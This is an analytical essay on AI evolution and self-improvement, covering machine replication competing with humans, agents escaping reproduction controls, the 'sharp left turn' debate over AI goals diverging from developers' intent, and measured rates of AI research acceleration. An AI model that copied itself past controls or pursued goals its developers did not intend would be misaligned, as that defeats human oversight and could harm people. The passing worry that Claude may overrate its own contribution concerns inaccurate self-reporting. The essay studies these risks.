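A machine that reproduced without permission would still depend on people for chips and electricity. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers cannot replace humans unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help, and keep getting better at it. Blackmore conceded in 2010 that people were still needed to run the power stations, though she expected their role to shrink.

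If the competition equations are changed so that machines depend completely on people, the machines can't drive people extinct but can still greatly reduce their number. Suppose both populations are measured as shares of the same capacity, and the number of machines can never exceed the number of people who maintain them. If the machines reach that limit and *a* is 1.5, the human population settles where S = 1 − 1.5S, at 40 per cent of its capacity. Independent machines with the same coefficient would eliminate the human population.

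Boudry points out that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations, though a host population can survive in a much reduced state. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers transmissible cancers, which began as cells in one animal's body and now spread between animals as separate lineages, but still depend entirely on their hosts. One has lived in dogs for thousands of years and seldom kills them. Another, which spreads when Tasmanian devils bite each other, helped cut their number from about 53,000 in the mid-1990s to about 17,000 in 2020.

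Rainey stresses that most things a lineage produces, including human tools and language, never break away like this. Some might instead become part of a new whole. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, suggest that as people and their AI grow more interdependent, natural selection could eventually act on them together. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to how complex cells arose from the merger of two microbes.

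For such a merger, people and AI would have to reproduce together. Rainey's earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes a simple way for this to happen. Parents' AI devices would learn from their owners, and parents would copy the contents to their children's devices. An AI that spread only in this way would depend on its owners having children, like a custom that passes only from parent to child. Commercial AI spreads mostly by sale and download, so it can become common even if its users have no children.

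Rainey also describes AI that people keep retraining but that does not reproduce. Such AI could change the conditions in which people live, and so affect human evolution, without becoming a replicator or joining a new individual. He says this description fits today's systems best. AI could therefore have very large effects on people even if none of the takeover arguments is right.

### Owners who coordinate

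Machines have owners, who could agree to slow the competition. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could thwart natural selection, but he thinks it would have to be unprecedented. He imagines a war in which commanders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, but are certain to lose if they refuse to use them while the enemy does. Both sides may use the weapons, even though both would prefer that neither did.

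A narrower rule is easier to agree on. Müller's group want AI reproduction to remain under central human control, and Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, objects to describing engineered systems in biological terms at all, because engineers are responsible for what they build in a way that nobody is responsible for true evolution. If she is right, a company that released a self-copying agent could not blame natural selection for the consequences.

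The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that control over reproduction has to be absolute, because anything less selects for variants that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Partial control does favour such variants, but a lineage may die out before one appears. Suppose that each agent makes ten copies in a round and controllers delete 95 per cent of them. Each agent then leaves half a successor on average, and the lineage dies out. A lineage that starts with 1,000 agents makes about 20,000 copies before it disappears. If one copy in a million can evade the controls, the chance that such a copy ever appears is about 2 per cent. A lineage that starts with a million agents makes about 20 million copies, and some will almost certainly escape.

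Imperfect control can therefore work if it starts while the population is small. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need a repeatable way to tell when a deployed system has become capable of evolving. Without one, regulators might not discover a population until it was too large to stop.

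## Arguments from the speed of culture to the speed of machine self-improvement

The time regulators would have to respond depends on how suddenly AI improves, which several writers have tried to predict from human history. Our species spent most of its existence making stone tools, then went from starting the first farms to landing on the Moon within about 12,000 years. Some writers expect machines that do their own research to bring a similar acceleration. Others think human progress sped up for a reason that doesn't apply to AI development.

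### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson quantified the argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which describes the last two million years as a sequence of growth modes, periods in which the world economy doubled at a steady rate until a faster mode took over. He used 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the older estimates come from population sizes and the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence. He added the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode, although he acknowledges that brain size doesn't translate directly into output.

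These are the doubling times in the version he prefers, from a revision of May 2000:

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson mentions computers that replace most human labour as a possible cause. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

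The caution is justified, because the forecast depends heavily on how he describes the past. He also fitted a simpler formula that adds four exponential curves. It matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. But it splits the industrial era into two modes, with doubling times of 58 and 15 years. The speed-ups then range from about 4-fold to 270-fold, and the next doubling time could be from two and a half weeks to four years.

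Three or four past speed-ups are also very few to forecast from. If we treat the four in the simpler formula as random draws from a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 95 per cent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about three hours to nearly 500 years. The same calculation for the preferred version gives half a week to seven weeks. That range looks precise only because the three speed-ups behind it happen to be close in size, which is true under only one of the two formulas.

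Hanson tested both formulas by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. World product grew 37-fold, while the simpler formula predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred one 22-fold. The preferred formula also puts the full arrival of the industrial mode, with its doubling time of 6.3 years, at 2020. But the economy's doubling time was moving away from 6.3 years. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay on the same kind of data, lists a doubling that took 15 years and ended in 1975, one that took 20 years and ended in 1995, and a later one that had already taken more than 20.

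The same history can also be read as growth that sped up more or less continuously for thousands of years, without separate modes. The earlier doublings in *Hyperbolic growth* took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100 and 40 years. If that reading is right, the Industrial Revolution was part of a long acceleration, and there is no set of jumps from which to predict another. But the best curve of this type that Hanson could fit had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinite output in 2004.

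World product also measures how much people make, not how quickly the things they make change. The 246-fold speed-up in its growth from hunting to farming is therefore a different quantity from the few-fold gap Perreault measured between how fast artefacts and animal bodies change.

### Yudkowsky's argument from reinvestment

Hanson's method takes the outside view, which predicts an event from similar past events and ignores its details. This often works well. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling when they finished last year than by planning each trip. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the method fails when the new event differs more from the past events than those events differ from each other. People then choose different sets of past events and get different answers. Hanson compared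 advanced AI with farming and industry, the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it with Moore's law, and one online commenter compared it with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts instead from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yudkowsky thinks whether it would follow depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

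He illustrates this with a nuclear reactor, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If an AI makes an improvement of 10 units and *k* is 0.8, the next improvement is 8 units, the one after that is 6.4, and the total never exceeds 50. If *k* is above 1, each improvement is larger than the last until something limits growth.

The delay also matters. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. By the same logic, an AI that can rewrite its own software in an hour would improve far faster than one that must wait years for a new chip factory, even if each step helped both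 equally.

Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that improving brains didn't become drastically harder as they got better, though he calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". Culture then added farming, science and computers, but nobody could use these to enlarge their own brain, speed up its neurons or change how it learns. An AI could do the equivalent of all three, so Yudkowsky expects it to improve much faster than human civilisation has.

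This argument relies on a difference between culture and machines, whereas Hanson's relies on a similarity. Yudkowsky explicitly rejects the idea that a single law of growth covers evolution, economies and AI. If he is right, the speed of culture shows roughly what minds can do without improving themselves, but gives no estimate of what self-improving minds could do.

He also compares evolution with engineering. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, which would be about 19,000 years for humans, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. The comparison exaggerates a real difference, because it counts the time the mutation takes to spread but only the time the programmer takes to write the program.

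Yudkowsky's simplest illustration uses Moore's law. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that the researchers then start running on those computers. The next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this figure, but he does think faster researchers would make faster progress.

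How much progress speeds up depends on the parts of the work that faster thinking can't shorten. If 6 of the original 18 months are spent building a factory and can't be shortened, successive doublings take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and never less than 6. Progress approaches three times its original speed, but it settles into ordinary exponential growth instead of exploding.

### The sharp left turn

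Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares uses human evolution to make a claim that doesn't require machines to improve themselves. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some AI will begin to work well far outside the situations its developers trained it in. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world. Its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intended, would not carry over to these new situations. Soares calls this combination a "sharp left turn".

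His model is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it did so through appetites such as hunger and sexual desire. It never selected people for building rockets, but their general intelligence was enough to build them. People also became able to understand that their appetites had served to multiply their genes, but they invented condoms rather than adopting that aim as their own.

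Soares expects the same asymmetry in AI because many different kinds of training teach the same useful ways of thinking. Accurate arithmetic, for example, helps an AI whether its goal is to cure diseases or to cause them. In his view, no comparable pressure moves an AI's goals towards those its developers intended, so it could keep getting more capable after training had stopped constraining its goals.

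The human case supports the claim about goals better than the prediction of disaster. The spread of small families shows that people aren't trying to maximise their descendants. But there are about eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so general intelligence has so far multiplied human genes enormously.

Soares mentions an obvious objection to the claim about speed. Perhaps humans pulled ahead because they invented culture, and no AI that grows up inside an existing culture can gain the same advantage over it. He chooses not to argue the point.

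### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, turned that objection into a full argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He begins with how much learning is lost when an animal dies. Over its life an animal learns a great deal about where to find food and what to avoid. Its offspring inherit its genes but almost none of this knowledge, so they have to start again. The species improves only through small changes in which genes are common, one per generation.

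Culture lets people keep part of what each generation learns. To estimate the effect, Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 631 million seconds:

2 × 631 million = about 1.26 billion updates per generation

1.26 billion / 10,000 = about 126,000 updates that culture keeps

He divides by 10,000 because he assumes that one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the lasting store of human knowledge. He rounds the result and says that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

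Only the length of a generation is close to a measurement. The two updates a second and the one part in 10,000 are guesses, which Pope presents as conservative, and the result changes in proportion to each of them:

| Share of learning that culture keeps | Cultural updates per generation |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 |
| 1 in 30 million | 42 |

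The last row is there because Perreault found that artefacts change roughly 35 to 42 times as much per human generation as we would expect of animal bodies. Perreault measured changes in size while Pope counts steps of learning, so the finding doesn't refute Pope. But it does show that we can infer little from the figure of 100,000 about how fast any particular thing changes.

The calculation also equates one update in one brain with one round of natural selection in a whole population. Pope thinks a brain probably gains more from each update than a species gains from each generation. But selection can act on hundreds of genes at once, and a single update in a brain may only store something minor, such as where someone left their keys. Counting a single brain could also make the figure too low, because many people learn at the same time, though much of what they learn is the same.

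Pope's conclusion requires only that the number be very large. If brains were already learning a vast amount that was lost at death, even a slightly better way to preserve it would have sped up progress sharply, without any sudden improvement in the learning itself.

He then argues that AI developers have no similar store of discarded learning to recover. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the resulting model, rather than deleting what it learned over billions of steps and making one small adjustment to the next model's design. OpenAI predicted parts of GPT-4's performance using models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so even if it could have recovered all the effort that went into those trials, it would have gained little.

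Saving the training of earlier models would help a little, but it would not make progress a thousand times faster. Developers usually start each new model from scratch, which looks like the waste that culture ended, but each generation of models has used far more computing power than the last. If each one uses ten times as much, all the earlier ones together used only 11 per cent as much as the newest.

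A developer who wanted to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism would have to build one learning process inside another, give the inner one billions of times as much learning as the outer one, and let it run without supervision. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do that. He thinks progress could become very fast in other ways, such as AI systems doing AI research or gathering their own training data, but he argues that we can't learn anything from the human jump about how either would go.

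He also rejects the comparison with condoms. He argues that a modern human is a new learner who grew up with new experiences, not an ancient human trained in one world and then moved to another. So the difference between ancient and modern behaviour isn't an example of training that failed to carry over.

### What culture actually changed

Pope's argument depends on his explanation of the human jump, which Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, disputes. Before humans existed, animals already passed things on in many ways besides genes. Mothers influence their young through hormones, beavers leave dams, and young animals imitate their parents. The saddlebacks Jenkins studied learned their songs from neighbours.

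Kulveit also points to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal do the same. They make up about a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex. Scientists still disagree about how much they contribute to imitation. But if he is right, monkeys already had a good deal of machinery for copying behaviour, and it would be odd for evolution to have left such a large benefit unused for so long.

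Pope answers that these older channels were full. Suppose that genes add one unit of useful information per generation, and that parents can teach their young 50 units but never more. After 100 generations the species has 150 units. Teaching has given it a head start, but it still gains only one unit per generation. If each generation could instead add 50 lasting units to what it inherited, the species would have 5,100 after the same time. On this view, humans were the first to have a channel that didn't fill up.

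That fits the long period in which stone tools hardly changed, but not the later record as well. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If the ability to store more knowledge appeared with the species, something else must explain the delay. Small populations could be part of the answer, since fewer people make fewer discoveries and lose more of them when a skilled person dies.

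Kulveit suggests instead that people stumbled on something specific. He imagines a world where repeating one short, exact phrase gives an ancestor magical powers and a 50 per cent advantage. The ancestor could have had enough memory for the phrase long before anyone said it, and the advantage would still appear only once someone did. Language may have been more like discovering that phrase than like gaining a larger memory. If so, AI might also improve suddenly after one discovery, even if developers waste very little computing power.

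Kulveit argues that nobody, including him, understands the origin of human culture well enough to say that its cause is absent from AI. This is a good reply to Pope's strongest claim, that we should ignore evolution when we forecast AI. But it gives Soares no more support, because if nobody understands the event, we can't infer from it that AI will jump either.

Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, thinks Pope's explanation covers only part of what makes culture powerful. People generate ideas and pass them on, but they also select the good ones and keep building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them new data. They can tell which ideas make sense, discard those that don't, and stop teaching them.

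AI can do something similar where a computer can check the answers, as in chess or formal proofs, but no such checker exists for military strategy or running a business. Byrnes wrote that publicly available models lacked the full combination of generating, selecting and accumulating ideas, but warned that this could soon change. If AI acquires the missing parts, it could go far beyond existing human knowledge, even though today's models already learn from human culture.

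Limited judgement would slow this down. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and its judgement is right 90 per cent of the time. It accepts 9 good proposals and 99 bad ones. If it then builds on everything it has accepted, most of what it builds on is wrong. If its judgement is right 99.9 per cent of the time, it accepts about 10 good proposals and 1 bad one. A modest improvement in selection can therefore greatly change what accumulates, which is a possible source of sudden progress that Pope's calculation leaves out.

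Byrnes, however, thinks evolution is not a great analogy for how developers train AI. He replaces it with a fictional version of human history, from which he draws reasons for both reassurance and concern.

### How much one jump can prove

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects to Pope's standard of evidence. He thinks that if we may ignore a past event whenever we understand its mechanism and that mechanism doesn't directly apply to AI, we would have to throw out nearly every argument from history. He also argues that if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would surely count that as evidence against a jump in AI, so the jump that did happen should count as some evidence for one.

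Pope replied that the human jump supports a general tendency towards jumps only if it would have been unlikely without that tendency. Soares's argument implies that it would have been unlikely, but Pope thinks it was almost certain to happen anyway, because culture released such a large reserve of learning.

Suppose we start with a 20 per cent chance that learning systems in general tend to jump, and suppose this tendency would have made the human jump certain. Seeing the jump raises our estimate to 83 per cent if it had a 5 per cent chance of happening without the tendency, and to 33 per cent if it had a 50 per cent chance. If the jump was certain either way, as Pope says, the estimate stays at 20 per cent. The two sides can therefore agree on every fact about the jump and still disagree about how strongly it supports a general tendency.

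Pope's position requires high confidence in his explanation. Kulveit's objections make such confidence hard to justify. Moderate confidence seems more reasonable, and the human jump then counts as weak evidence for a general tendency. It is even weaker evidence about the size of another jump. Even if we were sure one was coming, we couldn't infer from culture's lead over genes whether AI would become twice or a million times as fast as culture.

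Mowshowitz also finds Pope's reply about condoms less comforting than it sounds. If people behave differently today because they are new learners with new experiences, he argues, AI developers should expect similar surprises, because developers also keep training new systems in new ways on new data.

Adding more transitions doesn't help much. The two that people cite most often are the origin of life, which introduced natural selection, and the origin of human culture, and these had different causes. Farming and industry bring the total to four, but they are not independent of each other, because both happened to the same species and industry grew out of societies that already farmed.

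Lists of transitions also leave out the failures. Suppose ten new ways of passing on information have appeared on Earth and two of them led to much faster change. A history of great accelerations would contain only those two. Birdsong, for example, is a cultural system that has not led to anything like technology. If DNA replaced RNA as the store of genes, at least one successful new system evolved more slowly than the one it replaced.

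We would also see human culture in our past however unlikely it was, because nobody discusses the origin of culture on planets where it never appeared. Yudkowsky raises the same problem for the evolution of intelligence. If only one planet in a million develops a species like ours, everyone who asks how likely that was still lives on one of those planets. The human case shows that such a jump is possible, but we can infer very little from it about how often one happens.

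### What machines would have to share with culture

Comparing machines with culture is more useful if the comparison concerns specific causes. Four features could make machines improve faster than culture, just as some of them made culture evolve faster than genes: easier copying, better retention of what has been learned, deliberate variation, and the ability to improve the process that produces improvements.

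A company can copy a trained model to another computer in minutes, while raising and training an engineer takes more than 20 years. But more workers don't always mean faster progress. Yudkowsky observes that Intel has not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, presumably because many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. He expects larger, faster or better-designed minds to matter more than additional ones. Copying would therefore help most with work that a company can divide into independent parts, such as testing thousands of possible drugs.

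Retention is harder to judge. A model loses none of its skills while stored on a disk, and every copy has all of them, whereas much of what a surgeon knows is lost when she retires. If Pope's own estimate is right and culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, a system that kept everything might accumulate up to 10,000 times as much. The real benefit would be far smaller, because most of what anyone learns, such as the layout of their kitchen, is useless to others.

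AI also loses some of what it learns. Kulveit gives the example of explaining something new to GPT-4 and then opening a new conversation, where nothing from the explanation remains. An animal's learning is lost in a similar way when it dies. A reliable way to keep the useful part of this learning could produce a jump of the kind Pope rules out, but none of these writers estimates how much useful learning is lost.

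Yudkowsky considers the possibility that most of the benefit of retaining knowledge comes from being able to retain any. A species that goes from retaining none of what it learns to retaining 1 per cent can start to accumulate knowledge, and going from 1 to 99 per cent might add much less. He doubts that humans have already gained most of what is available, and points out that the printing press appears to have brought enormous benefits long after speech and writing. This is a fair point, but one more large gain doesn't show how many remain.

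Deliberate variation gives machines less of an advantage, because human engineers already use it. Culture gained a large advantage over genes when people began to change tools on purpose instead of waiting for accidents. An AI that designs other AIs could try more designs than people do and might choose them better, but it would be replacing engineers who already design on purpose.

Machines could differ most from culture in their ability to improve whatever does the improving. People have long had a limited version of this ability. Writing, universities and computers all made further inventions easier, while the brains doing the inventing stayed much the same. The results are mixed. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspects that science has grown less efficient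 about as fast as it has added researchers.

AI research could remove the limit that brains placed on this process, since a system might improve the abilities it uses to do research. It could also run into the same falling returns that Yudkowsky sees in science. Human inventors have never been able to redesign their own minds, so estimates of how strong the effect of self-improvement would be have to rely on evidence about AI systems.

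## How fast AI systems are changing, and whether the change feeds itself

Two organisations publish the best-known measurements of how fast AI improves. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests into one index. Both found that improvement was already fast and sped up in 2024. These measurements don't show whether the speed-up was caused by AI systems or by people using more money and more chips.

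### The length of a task

METR gives models tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and measures or estimates how long the same tasks take skilled people. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR can fit a curve and find the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. A horizon of one hour means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model needs.

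*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, covered 11 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. Their horizons doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 |
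| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 |

The doubling time was 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks, because with the old tasks the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. When METR changed the tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although the models were the same.

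Long tasks are expensive to time, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its new set that were eight hours or longer. It estimated the rest. By spring 2026 the best models had reached the limit of the test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, about the most METR could measure without new tasks.

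Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is slower than the January figure for models since 2024, but a change of tasks alone could produce a difference that large.

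A model with a time horizon of a week succeeds only half the time on 40-hour tasks, so we can't leave it alone for a week. If its chance of failing is the same in each hour of a task, it succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 13 hours, and at least 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. But the choice of success rate hardly affects how fast the horizon grows. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) compares METR's original estimates, in which the horizon doubles every 212 days at a 50 per cent success rate and every 213 days at 80 per cent.

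### Converting the horizon to darwins

A doubling every 196 days is about 1.3 million darwins, nearly four times the rate of Moore's law and about 190 times that of a typical artefact in Perreault's data over seven years. The doubling time since 2024 gives 2.9 million darwins, or 2.3 million with the old tasks.

These figures are fragile because the length of a task isn't a dimension of the model. If a task that takes twice as long is four times as hard, the rate doubles when we measure difficulty instead of length. If it is only 1.4 times as hard, the rate halves. An arrowhead's length and volume also change at different rates, but we can use geometry to convert one into the other, and nobody knows how to convert hours into difficulty.

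METR also fits its trend to the best models of their time. A record can't fall, but the average thickness of pots can, and such reversals are one reason why measured rates of change in artefacts are lower over long intervals. A comparable archaeological measure would track only the longest arrowhead anyone had made by each date.

### An index without a zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers many more models. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that the figures from before 2023 are very uncertain. A later Epoch AI analysis starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, the best reasoning models have gained a nearly steady 14 points a year, while the best other models have gained 6.

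The index can't be converted to darwins, because a darwin measures proportional change and so needs a scale on which zero means none of the quantity being measured. The index, like the Celsius scale, has no such zero. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius looks like a doubling, but in Fahrenheit the same rise is from 50 to 68, an increase of 36 per cent.

Epoch's table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, without the uncertainty ranges that other models have, so these two scores probably fix the scale. The models came out 413 days apart, so the rise from 130 to 150 would be a rate of about 127,000 darwins. If Epoch had set the two scores at 30 and 50 instead, the rate would be about 452,000 darwins.

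Haldanes calculated from the raw scores would avoid this problem. Moving the zero changes neither the difference between two averages nor the standard deviation, and stretching the scale multiplies both by the same factor. But we would have to decide which models to count as the population. Models released in April 2026 scored from 142 to 162, so the result would depend heavily on whether we included the small and cheap ones. We would also need a generation time for models, which is no easier to define than one for songs.

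### Doing the same with less computing power

Algorithmic efficiency does have a true zero. Efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability, so it doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

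Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. One is 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, while others are 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power developers need for the same ability falls about sixfold each year. In darwins, the estimates range from about 400,000 to 2.3 million. Some of these studies cover only a model's initial training, and others cover the whole process. Companies have also published little about the computing power they have used since 2024.

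### When improvement feeds itself

Suppose AI systems do all the research on making AI more efficient. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. But discoveries get harder to make, because researchers find the easy ones first. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger.

Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each new doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did, and the AI systems work twice as fast as before. The time for each doubling is therefore the time for the previous one multiplied by

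2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1.2 times | 25 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
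| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

When *r* is 2, the doublings take 1 year, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and so on. Their total never exceeds about 3.4 years, however many we include, so under the formula efficiency becomes infinite within that time. When *r* is 0.5, the doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, and progress soon becomes very slow.

We couldn't easily tell these futures apart at first. The first three doublings take 2.7 years if *r* is 1.2 and 3.6 years if it is 0.8, and current estimates of efficiency are too rough to distinguish the two.

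AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham's group use a more general condition. They multiply three numbers: the return to research (*r*), how much research speeds up when models become more capable, and how much more capable models become when efficiency rises. Progress accelerates without extra people or chips only if the product is greater than 1.

They estimate *r* at about 1, because both efficiency and the inputs to research have roughly tripled each year. Based on Epoch's work, they assume that the index rises about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of *e*. With these figures, the product exceeds 1 only if each point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports about their own work.

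At these values, doubling efficiency raises the index by 4.5 points and makes research about 1.5 times as fast. But the next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes about a third longer. In practice, progress doesn't slow down like this because companies keep adding chips and staff.

The threshold of 15 per cent is only as good as the estimate of *r*, and the published rates of efficiency growth give very different answers. If research inputs triple each year in every case, the condition becomes:

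| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Extra research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7.3% |

Cunningham and colleagues publish only the row for threefold growth. With Epoch's sixfold estimate, the 9 per cent would be almost enough for self-sustaining acceleration, and with tenfold growth it would be more than enough. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet strong enough is therefore reasonable but not secure. They also find that the figure has been rising, and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

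### Where the formula breaks

The formula assumes that *r* stays constant and that faster thinking speeds up everything, but research also needs experiments. Cunningham's group cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024, and 90 per cent for experiments and other training. An AI that thinks of ideas a hundred times as fast still has to wait for chips to test them. Shortages of data, electricity or human judgement could also slow research.

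Uneven progress causes a related problem. If training a model has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, training still needs about half the original computing power. Overall efficiency doesn't quite double, and further work on that step gains almost nothing. Some steps also have little room to improve. A program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can't become more than twice as fast. Cunningham's group therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve whatever is holding it back.

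The economist Phil Trammell argues in a report that limits on working in parallel could also delay runaway progress, even after AI does all the research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the report.

Money can ease some of these limits. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make better models. Cunningham's group think this loop could keep progress accelerating even when the efficiency loop can't, although building data centres takes longer than changing code.

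The acceleration might also be narrow. AI could get much better at optimising code and other work that a computer can check, while improving slowly at everything else. A loop like that would meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration but might barely change the economy.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun publishing figures on how much of its research AI does. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figures use a scale designed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, AI either led or did large parts of a task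 under close direction, but it was fully autonomous in none of it.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and separate Claude models judged the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the 26 per cent figure is too high, but a constant bias couldn't easily explain a rise from 1 to 26 per cent.

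The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done. If 26 per cent of the work took no time and the rest went on as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the slowest step at Anthropic is now checking code, because Claude writes it faster than people can review it.

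Anthropic's estimates of how much AI has sped up its research have ranged from at least 1.5 times to just under 2. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company said in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just below 2 but called a figure above 2 plausible. In documents published with two later models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 and at about 1.7, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

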